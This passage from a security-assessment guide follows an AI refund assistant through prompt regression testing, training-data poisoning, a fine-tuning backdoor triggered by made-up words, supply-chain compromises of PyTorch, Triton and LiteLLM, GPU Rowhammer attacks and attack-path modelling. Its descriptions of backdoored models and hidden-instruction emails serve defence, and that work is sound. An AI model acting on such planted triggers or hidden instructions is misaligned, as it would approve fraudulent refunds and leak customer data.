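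Old versions are useful for testing as well as for rolling back. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under successive system prompts that xAI had used, and found that the answers changed. The retailer can likewise run a fixed set of refund emails through successive versions of its own prompts and compare the replies.

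The number of emails depends on the size of the change she wants to detect. For an 80% chance of telling failure rates p₁ and p₂ apart at the 5% significance level, each version needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

For failure rates of 1% and 3%, this gives 7.85 × 0.039 / 0.0004, or about 765 tests of each version. She would expect roughly 8 failures from the old version and 23 from the new one. With only 300 tests of each, she would have about a 40% chance of detecting the difference. The difference matters because, at $60 per wrong payment, a rise from 1% to 3% would cost the retailer another $12,000 a month if the clerks caught none of the errors. Detecting a rise from 1% to 5% would take only about 280 tests of each version.

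If both versions draft decisions for the same emails, she can compare them email by email and may need fewer emails. In the best case, where the new version repeats all the old mistakes and adds its own, about 400 are enough. In the worst case she still needs 765, so that is the safer number to plan for. If two experienced clerks each spend five minutes per email deciding the correct answer, preparing the set takes about 130 hours of work, but the retailer can use it for every later change. The retailer should replace some of the emails regularly, because a team that keeps editing a prompt until it passes will eventually fit the prompt to those particular emails.

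Both runs need the live system's temperature, the same tools and the same scoring method. About one harmless change in 20 will appear to make a difference by chance, and a result that isn't significant doesn't prove that nothing changed. To separate the effects of fine-tuning, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares the original model, the fine-tuned model and a version trained on similar but harmless data. It reports refusals, ability and coherence separately from misalignment.

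Even a careful comparison can miss deliberate tampering. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that gave seriously harmful answers to 4.2% of harmful requests, but to 63.3% when three made-up words followed the request. If an outside contractor does the fine-tuning, the retailer should keep the training data and be able to repeat the training.

Passwords and permissions don't belong in the prompt, because an attacker who gets the model to repeat its instructions will see everything in them. If the retailer keeps both in ordinary software, an edit to the prompt can make the drafts worse but can't give anyone new access.

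### Fraud among the old refund decisions

If the retailer fine-tuned its model on 50,000 past decisions and the clerks had missed fraud in 1% of them, the model trained on 500 examples of approving a false claim. The other 49,500 decisions may not dilute these, since Souly and colleagues found in their poisoning experiments that the number of bad examples mattered more than their share of the training data.

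The damage depends on what the frauds have in common. If they look exactly like honest claims, the model has no pattern to learn from them and will do little worse than the clerks. If the clerks often overlooked delivery signatures that contradicted the customer's story, the model may learn to ignore signatures. If a gang repeatedly claimed to have received empty phone boxes, the model could have learned to approve that claim.

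Broad misalignment is less likely, because an approved false claim doesn't look malicious and Schreiber and Goldstein found the consistent effect only in very large models. But the fish recipes show that a model that passes tests on ordinary emails may still fail on emails that resemble the fraudulent ones.

The assessor can look for the missed frauds by matching old approvals against later evidence, such as reversed card payments, warehouse inspections and accounts the retailer closed for fraud. She sets aside 100 of the confirmed cases for testing and has the analyst train two versions without them. The first version is trained on all the remaining decisions, and the second on the same decisions with the other confirmed frauds removed. About 100 cases are enough to tell a 10% approval rate from 25%. If the first version approves many more of the test cases than the second, the missed frauds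 in the training data have made it more likely to approve false claims, and the retailer should use the cleaned data. If the two versions perform alike, frauds that nobody has confirmed may still be affecting both.

Quarterly retraining can repeat the problem, and the decline may be too gradual to detect by comparing each version with the previous one. If the failure rate rises by half a percentage point each quarter, it goes from 1% to 3% in a year, but a test designed to detect a two-point rise will usually miss every step. The assessor should therefore also compare each new version with the first approved one, and the retailer should keep that version's weights in case it has to return to them.

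## Assessing the code that runs the system

An attacker who takes over the program that runs the refund assistant's model can replace the model's draft with his own text, without having to trick the model. Tests of the model and its settings would not reveal this risk, because the attacker would change the text after the model had written it. The assessor therefore also has to examine the ordinary software around the model.

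### The software between the email and the draft

When the refund assistant starts, a loader reads the weights file from disk into the GPUs' memory. When an email arrives, another program combines it with the system prompt and the order record. Developers often build this program with an agent framework, a library of ready-made code for assembling prompts and calling tools. The program sends the combined text to an inference server, which queues requests, runs the model and returns the answers. Tool connectors link the program to other software, such as the order database. All of this code relies on packages that other people wrote, and those packages rely on others (their dependencies), so a programmer who chooses ten packages may install a hundred.

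The model's own safeguards are in its weights, and they work only if the surrounding software passes text to and from the model unchanged. Lai and Spring's CISA post, *Software Must Be Secure by Design, and Artificial Intelligence Is No Exception*, notes that an attacker can change a model's outputs by compromising the system underneath it.

### Model files that run code

A model file can contain more than numbers, and opening one from a stranger can amount to running a stranger's program. PyTorch, a widely used library for building and running neural networks, can save models in a Python format called pickle, which stores instructions for rebuilding the saved objects. Those instructions can include running other code. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) reports that more than 100 malicious models were found on Hugging Face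 in early 2024, and that others were still there a year later.

PyTorch has a restricted loading mode for files that should contain only weights. In April 2025 its maintainers disclosed that a malicious file could run code even in this mode. OSV's *CVE-2025-32434* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. It affects PyTorch versions up to 2.5.1 and is fixed in 2.6.0. A second flaw in the same mode followed in January 2026. OSV's *GHSA-63cw-57p8-fm3p* (2026) rates it 8.8 and lists 2.10.0 as the first safe version. If a supplier says it uses this mode, an assessor therefore also needs to know which version of PyTorch it runs.

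Even the newest version of a library may still be vulnerable. Smith and Ingram describe how Keras, another library, added a safe mode but kept its vulnerable code for loading older files. An attacker can exploit that code by supplying a file in the old format.

A better remedy is a file format that can't contain code. Safetensors, for example, stores only the weights and a short description of them, though a program that reads such files can still have bugs. The assessor should ask the retailer to use this format for both the downloaded model and its own fine-tuned version.

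### A chain of flaws in an inference server

Suppose the refund assistant's model runs on Triton, an open-source inference server from the chipmaker NVIDIA. In May 2025 the security company Wiz told NVIDIA about three flaws in Triton. According to Wiz's *Breaking NVIDIA Triton*, an attacker who combined them could take complete control of a server over the network, without a password. The attacker could then steal the models, read the data passing through them, change their answers and use the server to attack other machines.

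Each flaw looks less serious on its own. NVIDIA rated the main one, CVE-2025-23319, at 8.1. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-23320* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, scores the second at 7.5, and BeyondMachines' *Vulnerability chain in NVIDIA Triton Inference Server enables complete AI server takeover* scores the third, CVE-2025-23334, at 5.9. NVIDIA fixed all three in version 25.07, which it announced on 4 August 2025. NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025) refers customers to a guide on deploying Triton securely.

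Triton's users had no update to install for the 81 days between Wiz's report and the patch. During that time, a company would have been much harder to attack if its server accepted requests only from its own program than if it accepted them from anywhere on the internet.

### A package that stole passwords

LiteLLM is a Python package that gives programs a single way to call models from many providers. On 24 March 2026 attackers published two versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, that collected passwords and keys from the machines they ran on and sent them to an outside server. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) lists cloud credentials, database passwords and the keys used to log in to other machines among the targets.

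The attackers had reached LiteLLM through Trivy, a program that scans software for known security flaws. Five days earlier, somebody had released a malicious version of it. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), written by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, names three causes. LiteLLM's automated build system ran every step in one shared environment. That environment contained long-lived passwords for publishing new versions. The build system also did not specify which version of Trivy to use, so it apparently ran the malicious one, which could read the passwords.

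Accounts of the exposure differ. LiteLLM puts it at about 40 minutes. Willison (2026), in *25th March 2026*, repeats a count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes, based on public download data. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI runs the registry that distributed the package, so its times are probably the most reliable, but an assessor should search for installations in the whole window LiteLLM advises, which ends at 16:00 UTC. The download counts don't measure the number of victims, since one company's automated systems can download a package many times.

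Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image (a ready-to-run copy of the program with its packages) were not affected because the image used fixed package versions. LiteLLM released a clean version, 1.83.0, six days later, but updating did not protect credentials that had already been stolen. OSV's *GHSA-5mg7-485q-xm76* (2026) rates the incident critical and advises anyone who ran the malicious versions to revoke and replace every credential they could have reached. If the refund assistant had installed a malicious version, the retailer would have had to replace the password to its order database, and perhaps the one to its payment tool.

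### Whether attacks on the software are easier

Smith and Ingram of Sandia National Laboratories in the US claim that cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical attacks on the model. In a mathematical attack, someone might calculate tiny changes to a photograph of a school bus that make a model label it an ostrich. The most precise calculations need the model's weights, which an outsider often doesn't have, and attacks that work in a laboratory may fail in real conditions.

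The evidence for the comparison is thin. Smith and Ingram support it with a citation to one earlier paper and otherwise collect incidents and demonstrations. They don't count attacks of each kind or compare their costs. They also make the claim only "assuming cyber access", and gaining access is often the hardest part of an attack. The LiteLLM case weakens this objection, because the victims installed the malicious code themselves.

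A bigger limit is that the comparison covers only mathematical attacks. Prompt injection requires no calculation or access to the retailer's machines. A fraudster needs only an email address, so prompt injection is far easier than taking over the inference server. Smith and Ingram's claim is therefore plausible for an image classifier on a factory's internal network, but not for a language model that reads strangers' emails.

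The software attack can do more damage, however. One manipulated email to the refund assistant produces one bad draft, which loses at most $200 if the clerk misses it. Control of the server exposes all 10,000 emails a month. The assessor should therefore estimate how easy each attack is separately from how much damage it could do.

Lai and Spring argue that AI-specific weaknesses matter mainly once the rest of the system is secure. This is sensible advice about what to fix first, since a company with an unpatched server shouldn't spend its budget on elaborate tests of the model. But patching the server won't make the model less likely to follow a hidden instruction.

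### What a severity score leaves out

The scores above come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, for a flaw whose damage stays within the component that contains it,

score = impact + exploitability,

rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. Impact depends on how far an attacker could read, change or shut down the component. Exploitability depends on how easily he could do it.

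Experts can disagree about how severe a flaw is. GCVE's *CVE-2025-23319* (2025), another database entry, shows that both NVIDIA and NIST gave the main Triton flaw an impact of 5.9, the highest value in this version of the formula. NVIDIA judged the attack complex and gave the flaw an exploitability of 2.2, for a total of 8.1, while NIST judged the attack simple and gave the flaw 3.9, for a total of 9.8.

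The impact half of the score is the greater problem for an assessor. Triton gets the same 5.9 on a spare test machine as on a server that stores the password to a payment tool, because the people who publish scores can't know what each customer has connected. Version 4 of CVSS has three separate ratings for damage to connected systems, but the published score for the PyTorch flaw sets them all to "none". Customers can adjust a score for their own circumstances, and the assessor should ask whether the retailer does.

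The table shows how the order can reverse. The flaws and deadlines are assumptions.

| Where the flaw is | Published score | What an attacker could reach | When the retailer should patch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test machine with invented emails and no network connection | 9.8 | Nothing of value | With the monthly updates |
| Server that runs the model | 8.1 | Customers' emails and every draft | Within two days |
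| Connector whose password opens the whole order database | 5.9 | Every customer's address and purchases | The same day |

Applying least privilege to the connector's password would make the third flaw less urgent.

Each score covers a single flaw, so scores also understate the risk of flaws that attackers chain together. A company that treated only scores of 9 or more as urgent would have postponed fixing all three Triton flaws if it had used NVIDIA's score for the main one. Some incidents also have no standard score. Snyk's *Embedded Malicious Code Affecting litellm package, versions [1.82.7][1.82.8]* (2026) lists the malicious LiteLLM versions without a CVE number, the public identifier that many tools use to look up a flaw. A tool that relied only on CVE numbers would have missed them.

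Estimates of likelihood help, but they too describe attacks in general. Two days after the patch, CISA recorded no known exploitation of the main Triton flaw. In November 2026, a statistical forecast, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System, gave it a 1.6% chance of exploitation within 30 days. Neither assessment reflects whether the retailer's own server can be reached from the internet.

### Checking the retailer's software

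The assessor starts by listing every package, its version and the registry it came from. The AI bill of materials provides a first draft, but she may have to add indirect dependencies, the packages that other packages require. For example, GitLab's *GHSA-m9mp-6x32-5rhg* (2025) warns that the Python library scio allowed PyTorch versions from 2.3 upwards, so a company could install scio and still have the flawed loader.

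The registry matters because two packages can have the same name. Smith and Ingram describe a late 2022 attack in which someone uploaded a malicious package to PyPI under the name of one of PyTorch's own dependencies. Python's installer could pick the PyPI copy over the genuine one.

A lock file prevents some of these surprises. It records the exact version and hash of each package, so the installer rejects anything else. A list of names and versions without hashes is not enough, according to PyPI. Few LiteLLM users seem to have been this careful. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of all LiteLLM installations fetched the newest version. Willison cites a count in which 88% of 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM allowed the malicious versions.

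Model files need the same treatment as packages. A digital signature shows who published a file, but neither a signature nor a matching hash shows that the file is harmless. The retailer should first open any new file on a machine with no passwords and no network connection. If the retailer compresses the model to run on cheaper GPUs, the assessor should test the compressed version, because Smith and Ingram cite research in which compression itself triggered hidden bad behaviour.

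A scanner can compare the inventory with databases of known flaws and search model files for suspicious instructions. It can't find a flaw that nobody has reported, and it can itself be dangerous, as in the Trivy case. The retailer should keep the scanner on a fixed version and run it where it can't read any passwords.

Isolation limits the damage from whatever the scanner misses. The inference server should run without administrator rights and accept requests only from the program that assembles the text. The assessor can test the restriction on requests by trying to reach the server from a clerk's computer. She should also list every password stored on each machine, since a malicious package would steal them.

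For updates, PyPI recommends a "cooldown", in which the installer ignores any version less than, say, three days old. This would have kept out the malicious versions of LiteLLM and of telnyx, another package the attackers used. PyPI quarantined telnyx after 3 hours 42 minutes, well within the cooldown. But the same delay would leave a newly disclosed flaw open for three more days. PyPI therefore advises combining the cooldown with vulnerability scanning, so that security patches can skip the wait.

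The assessor can measure the retailer's patch time by counting the days from publication to installation for each of its last few security updates. Recent examples include the Triton update that NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2026) announced in May and another that AhnLab's *NVIDIA (Triton Inference Server) Product Security Update Recommendation for August 2026* (2026) reported three months later. Before each update goes live, the retailer should run its fixed set of refund emails, because a new inference server can change some drafts even if the model's weights stay the same.

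Official deadlines may come too late. Paganini (2026), in *U.S. CISA adds an Aquasecurity Trivy flaw*, reported on 27 March that CISA had added the Trivy compromise to its list of exploited flaws. CISA set the deadline for action at 9 April, more than two weeks after the attackers had used Trivy against LiteLLM, so a retailer that waited for the deadline could have lost its passwords long before.

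### Code and commands that the model writes

Software that checks what customers type may still use what the model writes without checking it. Smith and Ingram cite a flaw in LangChain, a popular agent framework. A component meant for arithmetic ran the model's text as Python code, so anyone who could influence that text could run code on the machine.

The retailer should treat the model's output like text a stranger typed into a web form, because the model may repeat something harmful from an email even when it is working properly. The refund assistant's program should accept only "approve" or "refuse" and an amount no higher than the customer paid, and send anything else to a clerk.

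Complete programs need stronger limits, because no simple check can show what a program will do. An agent that writes and runs code should do so in a sandbox without live passwords.

If the retailer's contractor uses an AI coding assistant to maintain the refund software, a programmer should review its changes as she would a stranger's, including any new packages, and test them before they go live. The assistant shouldn't be able to approve its own changes.

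### Reporting flaws

The Triton case shows how reporting usually works for ordinary software. Wiz told NVIDIA privately, NVIDIA acknowledged the report the next day, and both published on the day the patch came out. Users received a CVE number, a list of affected versions and an update to install.

Flaws in AI models fit this process less well, because many products may share one model or one structural weakness. Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms* reports that people who find such flaws often tell only one vendor. Lauren McIlvenny, who works on threat analysis at the university, thinks many flaws have probably gone unreported. Her claim is hard to check because nobody can count unreported flaws, and she has an interest in it because she advised the project that built the new reporting system.

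That system, FLARE-AI, appeared in July 2026. Anyone can fill in a form on its website to produce a report in a standard format that other software can read. The user chooses who receives the report, such as the model's developer, a website that hosts the model, a government agency or an incident database. The user can also send it to the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon, which has long coordinated reports of ordinary software flaws. Its staff can look for the same weakness in other vendors' products, contact those vendors and issue a CVE number.

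Sending a report to more people doesn't guarantee a fix, since many weaknesses in models have none. Companies that use the model still need to know about its weaknesses so they can limit what it can access.

If the retailer's testers find an email that makes the model approve any claim, they should report it to the model's developer and through FLARE-AI. The report should include the version number of the whole configuration, the text the model received, how many attempts the testers made and how many succeeded. Before sending the report, the testers should remove customers' details and any passwords that appear in the logs.

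## Assessing firmware and hardware

The retailer can update its software packages, but it can't replace the memory chips in a rented machine, and it has just as little control over the firmware, the built-in software that starts and runs the hardware. An attacker who exploited a flaw at this level could read customers' emails or alter drafts, even if the retailer had secured everything above it. Few assessors can test a chip, and most don't need to, but they need to recognise when the hardware could affect the decision and know what to ask the company that owns it.

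### When to look this far down

Hardware is worth assessing when strangers share the GPU, when the organisation runs its own servers, when outsiders can physically access the machine, or when a failure would be catastrophic.

| Situation | What the assessor should do |
|---|---|
| Hosted model reached through an API | Ask the provider how it separates customers, then assume the level has failed and trace the harm |
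| Rented GPU that no other customer uses | Identify the card and its type of memory, and ask which memory protections are on |
| Rented GPU shared with strangers | Do the same, and get a price for an unshared card |
| The organisation's own servers | Also check the firmware versions and who can reach the controllers that manage the servers |
| Machine that outsiders can open, such as a scanner in a shop | Assume they can read whatever it stores, and keep valuable passwords off it |
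| System whose failure could kill people | Hire hardware specialists |

OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for scientific research, similarly tells its members to start with shared GPUs, GPUs with GDDR6 memory, and machines on which users can run any GPU program.

We assume that the refund assistant runs on an NVIDIA RTX A6000, a GPU with GDDR6 memory, and that the cloud company lets several customers take turns on each card. This puts the assistant in the third row. The retailer's managers may not know that they share a card, so the assessor should first ask the cloud company whether they do.

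### How reading memory can change it

The main memory of a computer or GPU stores each bit as an electric charge in a cell, and the cells sit in tightly packed rows. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh every row many times a second. Reading one row repeatedly makes the cells in neighbouring rows leak faster. If a cell loses enough charge before its next refresh, its bit flips. This effect is called Rowhammer.

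An attacker can use Rowhammer to change data he has no permission to access by repeatedly reading his own data next to it in memory. Permission checks don't detect this because he only reads data he is allowed to read. But he must run a program on the same GPU, which a fraudster who can only send emails cannot do.

A single flipped bit can do a lot of damage to a model. Many models store each weight in 16 bits, made up of a sign s, an exponent e and a fraction m:

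weight = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 15) × (1 + m/1024).

Flipping the exponent's highest bit from 0 to 1 adds 16 to the exponent, which multiplies the weight by 2¹⁶, or 65,536. A weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277, far larger than the other numbers in the same sum.

In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) demonstrated the first Rowhammer attack on a discrete GPU. They produced eight bit flips on an A6000 and showed that a single flip could cut the accuracy of five image-recognition models by 56% to 80%. They assumed that the attacker shared the GPU with the victim and that the card's error correction was off, which some cloud companies allow.

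None of the five models was a language model, so these figures are weak evidence of how far the refund assistant's accuracy would fall. The clerks would notice if every draft turned to nonsense, but a bit flip that spoiled only a few drafts would be harder to find.

### A defence that lasted about a year

NVIDIA responded in July 2025 by urging customers to turn on error-correcting code (ECC), as The Hacker News (2025) reported. ECC stores extra check bits alongside the data, apparently one byte for each 16-byte group on these GPUs. The card can repair a single flipped bit in a group, and it can detect two flipped bits but not repair them. Three flips can look like one, in which case the card changes the wrong bit and reports a successful repair.

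In 2026 three more attacks, GPUBreach, GDDRHammer and GeForge, went beyond damaging a model. A GPU keeps tables that record which parts of memory each program may use. An ordinary program could flip bits in these tables to gain access to memory that wasn't its own, including the main memory of the host (the computer that contains the GPU). The attacker could then control the whole machine. According to Tom's Hardware, researchers tested 25 GPUs with GDDR6 memory and found most of them vulnerable.

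GDDRHammer and GeForge worked only when the host's IOMMU was off. The IOMMU limits which parts of main memory a device such as a GPU can reach. Schneier notes in *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* that it is off by default in the computer's startup settings. GPUBreach worked even with the IOMMU on, but ECC stopped all three attacks.

In August 2026, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) described a much stronger attack. With ECC off, it caused between 72,000 and 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four models of NVIDIA workstation card. The table uses the paper's flip rates to compare the attacks on the A6000.

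| Attack | Flips per gigabyte | Protections that were off | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | 16 | ECC | Less accurate image models |
| GeForge (2026) | 18 | ECC and IOMMU | Control of the host |
| GPUBreach (2026) | 45 | ECC | Control of the host |
| GDDRHammer (2026) | 758 | ECC and IOMMU | Control of the host |
| GPUThor (2026), without ECC | 114,488 | ECC | Control of the host in about a minute |
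| GPUThor (2026), with ECC | Not given | None for one route, IOMMU for another | Crashes and control of the host |

A simple calculation helps to explain why ECC stopped being enough. It can't repair a group in which two bits have flipped. If n flips fall at random among N groups, the expected number of groups with two flips is about

n² / 2N.

Half a gigabyte contains about 33.6 million groups of 16 bytes. At GDDRHammer's rate, that much memory would have 379 flips and about 0.002 double flips, so an attacker would almost never find a double flip. At GPUThor's rate, it would have about 57,000 flips and 49 double flips. Lin and colleagues found 53 double flips in that much of the A6000's memory. From GDDRHammer to GPUThor, the number of flips grew about 150-fold, but the number that ECC couldn't repair grew more than 20,000-fold.

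### What GPUThor did with error correction on

In a separate test with ECC on, Lin and colleagues recorded 94 errors on the A6000 that the card detected but couldn't repair. Each error makes the card unusable until somebody resets it, and an attacker could cause about one an hour. If recovery takes 0.3 hours, the card is out of service for 0.3/1.3 of the time, or 23%.

The retailer could tolerate this because it has 14 days to pay a refund and its clerks can work without drafts for a day, but a hospital could not if it relied on the same card for urgent alerts.

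Taking over the host is more serious, though the evidence for it is narrower. Of the 94 errors, 26 were suitable for this because the GPU kept running for about a hundredth of a second after detecting them. This route required the IOMMU to be off. The researchers also found one triple flip that the card miscorrected without stopping, and used it to take over the host even with the IOMMU on. Preparing the attack took about four days, and the final stage took less than two minutes.

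The more alarming of these two results therefore rests on one error in one card. Other A6000s may have more such errors or none. The attacking program also had the GPU to itself, so the demonstration doesn't show how well the attack would work when several customers take turns using the GPU.

Press reports sometimes misstate what researchers tested. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* reports that the attack took over the host on all four cards with ECC on. But the researchers tested ECC only on the A6000, because they had rented the other three cards from a cloud provider that didn't let customers turn it on. An assessor who finds a frightening claim about her client's hardware should look up the tested card and settings in the original paper.

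NVIDIA's advice in 2025 was right for the attacks known at the time. A year later, an assessment that had marked the risk as solved by ECC was wrong, even if nothing on the machine had changed. The assessor should therefore record which attacks a control has withstood, and when. Even this record would not have warned her immediately, because the researchers told NVIDIA about GPUThor on 29 April 2026 but customers did not hear of it until late August.

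Advice to keep attackers off the card stayed effective for longer. In April 2026, EGI SVG (2026), which handles software vulnerabilities for a federation of European research computing centres, recommended ECC but also told sites to avoid sharing GPUs between customers. A site that had stopped sharing was still protected from other customers' programs in August.

### NVIDIA's new advice and the untested cards

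NVIDIA issued a new notice on 21 August 2026. According to OSG's summary, customers should keep ECC on but not treat it as a complete defence. They should also turn on the IOMMU and check that it works, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review who shares each GPU. A driver update alone doesn't solve the problem. For systems that need more assurance, NVIDIA recommends its data-centre products.

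The attack has no CVE number, so the assessor has to compare the hardware list with the notice herself. The researchers planned to publish their code on 15 November 2026, and she should assume that attackers can now use it.

GPUThor caused no flips on several other cards, including the L4, L40, A10 and RTX 4090. It also caused none on the A30, which uses a different kind of memory called HBM2. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated attack may work on these cards.

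Their results include no card with HBM3 or GDDR7, two newer types of memory. The Next Web reports that the researchers found no flips on GDDR7, but their list includes no GDDR7 card. Tom's Hardware does report that researchers tried the attacks from earlier in 2026 on GDDR7 cards without success. For HBM3, the assessor should write "not tested" rather than "not vulnerable".

Claims about the A100, an older data-centre GPU, also need careful wording. Lin and colleagues argue that its ECC has the same weakness, so a triple flip could let an attacker take over the GPU. But they have not shown that anyone can cause such a flip on an A100.

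### The computer that manages the server

Most servers contain a second, smaller computer called a baseboard management controller. It has its own processor, firmware and network connection, and administrators use it to restart the server or reinstall its software remotely, even when the main computer is off. According to TechSpot's *Nvidia workstation GPUs fall to first-ever GDDR6 Rowhammer bit-flip attack*, they can also use it to check whether a GPU's error correction (ECC) is on. An intruder who controlled it could do most of the same things.

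In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, controller firmware that several large server manufacturers use. An attacker who could reach the controller over a network could get past its login and take over the server. The flaw received a severity score of 10 out of 10. In June 2025 CISA added it to its list of flaws that attackers had exploited.

If the retailer ran its own servers, the assessor would compare each controller's firmware with the manufacturer's latest version and try to reach the controller from an ordinary office computer. That attempt should fail, because controllers belong on a separate network that only administrators can use. Updating the firmware usually requires taking the server out of service, so companies tend to postpone it.

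The retailer rents its machine, so it has to ask the cloud company about the firmware and hardware. If it rented a whole server, it should also ask what happens to the firmware between customers, because reinstalling the operating system doesn't remove malicious code that a previous customer left in the controller.

### Confidential computing and physical access

Ordinary encryption protects data on a disk or a network, but a computer normally has to decrypt the data to work on it. Confidential computing is meant to protect data during that work, even from the company that owns the machine. The processor encrypts the part of main memory that a customer's program uses. It also produces an attestation, a signed statement of which software is running and whether the protections are on. The customer's software checks the signature before it sends any data. Some NVIDIA GPUs can also support confidential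 computing and produce their own attestations.

The check depends on a secret signing key inside the processor. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix showed that an attack called TEE.fail could extract such keys from recent Intel and AMD processors. The attack used a device costing less than $1,000 to record the traffic between the processor and its memory. This traffic was encrypted, but the same data at the same address always produced the same scrambled text, which revealed enough to recover the keys.

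A dishonest operator with a stolen key could forge an attestation, and a customer's software would then accept a machine with no protection. The researchers showed that this could also undermine the attestation of NVIDIA's GPUs.

TEE.fail requires an attacker to open the server and have administrator rights on it. Intel and AMD say their products are not designed to stop physical attacks like this. Confidential computing is therefore still useful against a remote intruder or a curious administrator with no access to the building. It is weak evidence that a system is safe from a dishonest cloud company, or from a government that can order the company to cooperate. A customer who uses confidential computing should still ask where the machines are and who can enter the room.

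Physical access can defeat other protections as well. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* describes how a researcher disturbed the power supply of an NVIDIA cryptocurrency-mining card. She could then change settings that NVIDIA had meant to lock permanently at the factory, and turn an 8-gigabyte card into an 80-gigabyte one. Her attack did not involve confidential computing, but the retailer should keep it in mind if it ever installs scanners in its shops to grade returned goods, because a thief could take one home and work on it for months. A password stored in a scanner should open only that scanner's account.

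### What a tenant can do and what only the provider can do

A company that rents hardware can choose what to rent and what to install on it, but the provider controls most of the lower-level settings. An organisation with its own servers has to make those choices and manage the lower-level settings itself.

| Control | Who can apply it | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent an unshared card | Tenant | Higher rent | Malicious code in the tenant's own software |
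| Choose a card on which GPUThor caused no flips | Tenant | Perhaps higher rent, and new tests of the system | Attacks that nobody has found yet |
| Turn on ECC | Tenant, if the provider allows it | 6.25% of memory and up to 10% of speed | GPUThor |
| Keep other systems' passwords off the machine | Tenant | A little programming | Theft of the data on the machine |
| Watch the error counts | Either, but only the provider sees the whole machine | Staff time | Attacks that finish before anyone responds |
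| Turn on the IOMMU and check it | Provider | Configuration and testing | GPUBreach, and GPUThor's rare triple flips |
| Update the controllers' firmware | Provider | Time out of service | Flaws that nobody has reported |
| Restrict access to the building | Provider | Guards, locks and records | Dishonest staff with permission to enter |
| Install hardware with stronger protection | Provider | New machines | Unknown until researchers test it |

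ECC takes up 3 of the A6000's 48 gigabytes of memory, which matters if the model only just fits. ECC is still worth having, because it repairs accidental errors and stops every published attack on these cards except GPUThor.

A sudden rise in repaired memory errors may mean that an attack is in progress. But Lin and colleagues found that the error counter becomes unreliable after a few thousand errors. The counter also records a triple flip as a successful repair, so a low count doesn't prove that the memory is intact.

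Providers have a financial reason to keep sharing GPUs, since they can charge several customers for the same one. The Next Web points out that giving each customer a separate GPU would make rented time more expensive. The retailer's cloud company therefore probably won't stop sharing unless someone asks for a separate GPU and pays for it.

### The decision for the refund assistant

Suppose the shared card costs the retailer $300 a month and an unshared one costs $800. A fraudster who wants a $200 refund is unlikely to spend days attacking memory chips when he could send an email. The extra $500 a month would be hard to justify if wrong payments were the only risk.

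The risk to customers' data justifies more protection. The improved architecture gives the model only one order record at a time, but an intruder who controlled the host could copy every email and record as it arrived. The intruder needn't be interested in the retailer, because taking over the host would expose every company using it. The retailer said it would tolerate no leaks of addresses, so it should either pay for the unshared card or move to a type of card on which GPUThor caused no flips.

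A malicious package in the retailer's own software could use GPUThor even on an unshared card. The package could probably already read the emails passing through that software, so taking over the host would add little to the retailer's loss, though it would matter much more to the cloud company. For the retailer, the main effect would be that the package could bypass the limits placed on it, including the rule that the inference server runs without administrator rights. A fault that defeats several controls at once also affects how their failure rates combine.

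The assessor can do all this in a day or two. She asks the cloud company which card it uses, whether other customers share it, whether ECC and the IOMMU are on, and when it last updated the controllers' firmware. She also checks that the password to the payment tool is stored on another machine. If the cloud company won't answer, she records the card as shared and unprotected.

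## Combining the findings into one estimate of risk

The assessor has findings from every level, but she can't compare them directly. For example, the model obeys 5% of hidden instructions, the clerks miss 40% of bad drafts, and strangers share the GPU. The managers want to know whether wrong refunds will cost more than the $3,000 a month they are willing to lose, and which weakness to fix first. To answer both questions, she joins the findings into attack paths, then estimates how often each path ends in harm and what that harm costs.

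### From findings to attack paths

An attack path is the sequence of steps from an attacker's first access to the harm. The assessor can trace most paths on the drawing she made when she set the scope. She starts at each point an outsider can reach and follows the arrows to a harm.

| Where the attacker starts | What has to happen next | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| The inbox (workflow) | The model obeys a hidden instruction (model), the clerk approves the draft (human interaction) and the payment tool accepts the amount (architecture) | A false refund of up to $200 |
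| The inference server (code) | The server has an unpatched flaw, and the attacker can reach it over the network | A leak of customers' emails and order records |
| A rented share of the same GPU (hardware) | The attacker flips bits in memory and takes over the host | The same leak |

The last two paths lead to the same machine, so keeping less data on it would help against both. This overlap is hard to see in a list of findings sorted by level. Findings that aren't part of any path can be fixed later.

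Engineers use an event tree to estimate the probability of a path. The tree starts with an initiating event, such as the arrival of a hostile email, and branches at each control depending on whether it works. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) gives the example of a developer releasing a model that can devise convincing phishing schemes. The branches are yes/no questions, such as whether anyone adapts the model for attacks.

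A fault tree runs the other way, from an unwanted event back to its causes. It joins causes with AND if all of them must occur and with OR if one is enough. The assessor reasoned like this when she worked back from a $200 payment to the ways it could happen. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) names a 1975 reactor safety study published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission as the first large-scale use of both kinds of tree.

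### The refund assistant's event tree

The tree for the email path has two branching points, the model and the clerk. Every input is an assumption.

| Step | Where a real figure would come from | Chance | Number left each month |
|---|---|---|---|
| An email with hidden instructions arrives | A search of past emails | – | 10 |
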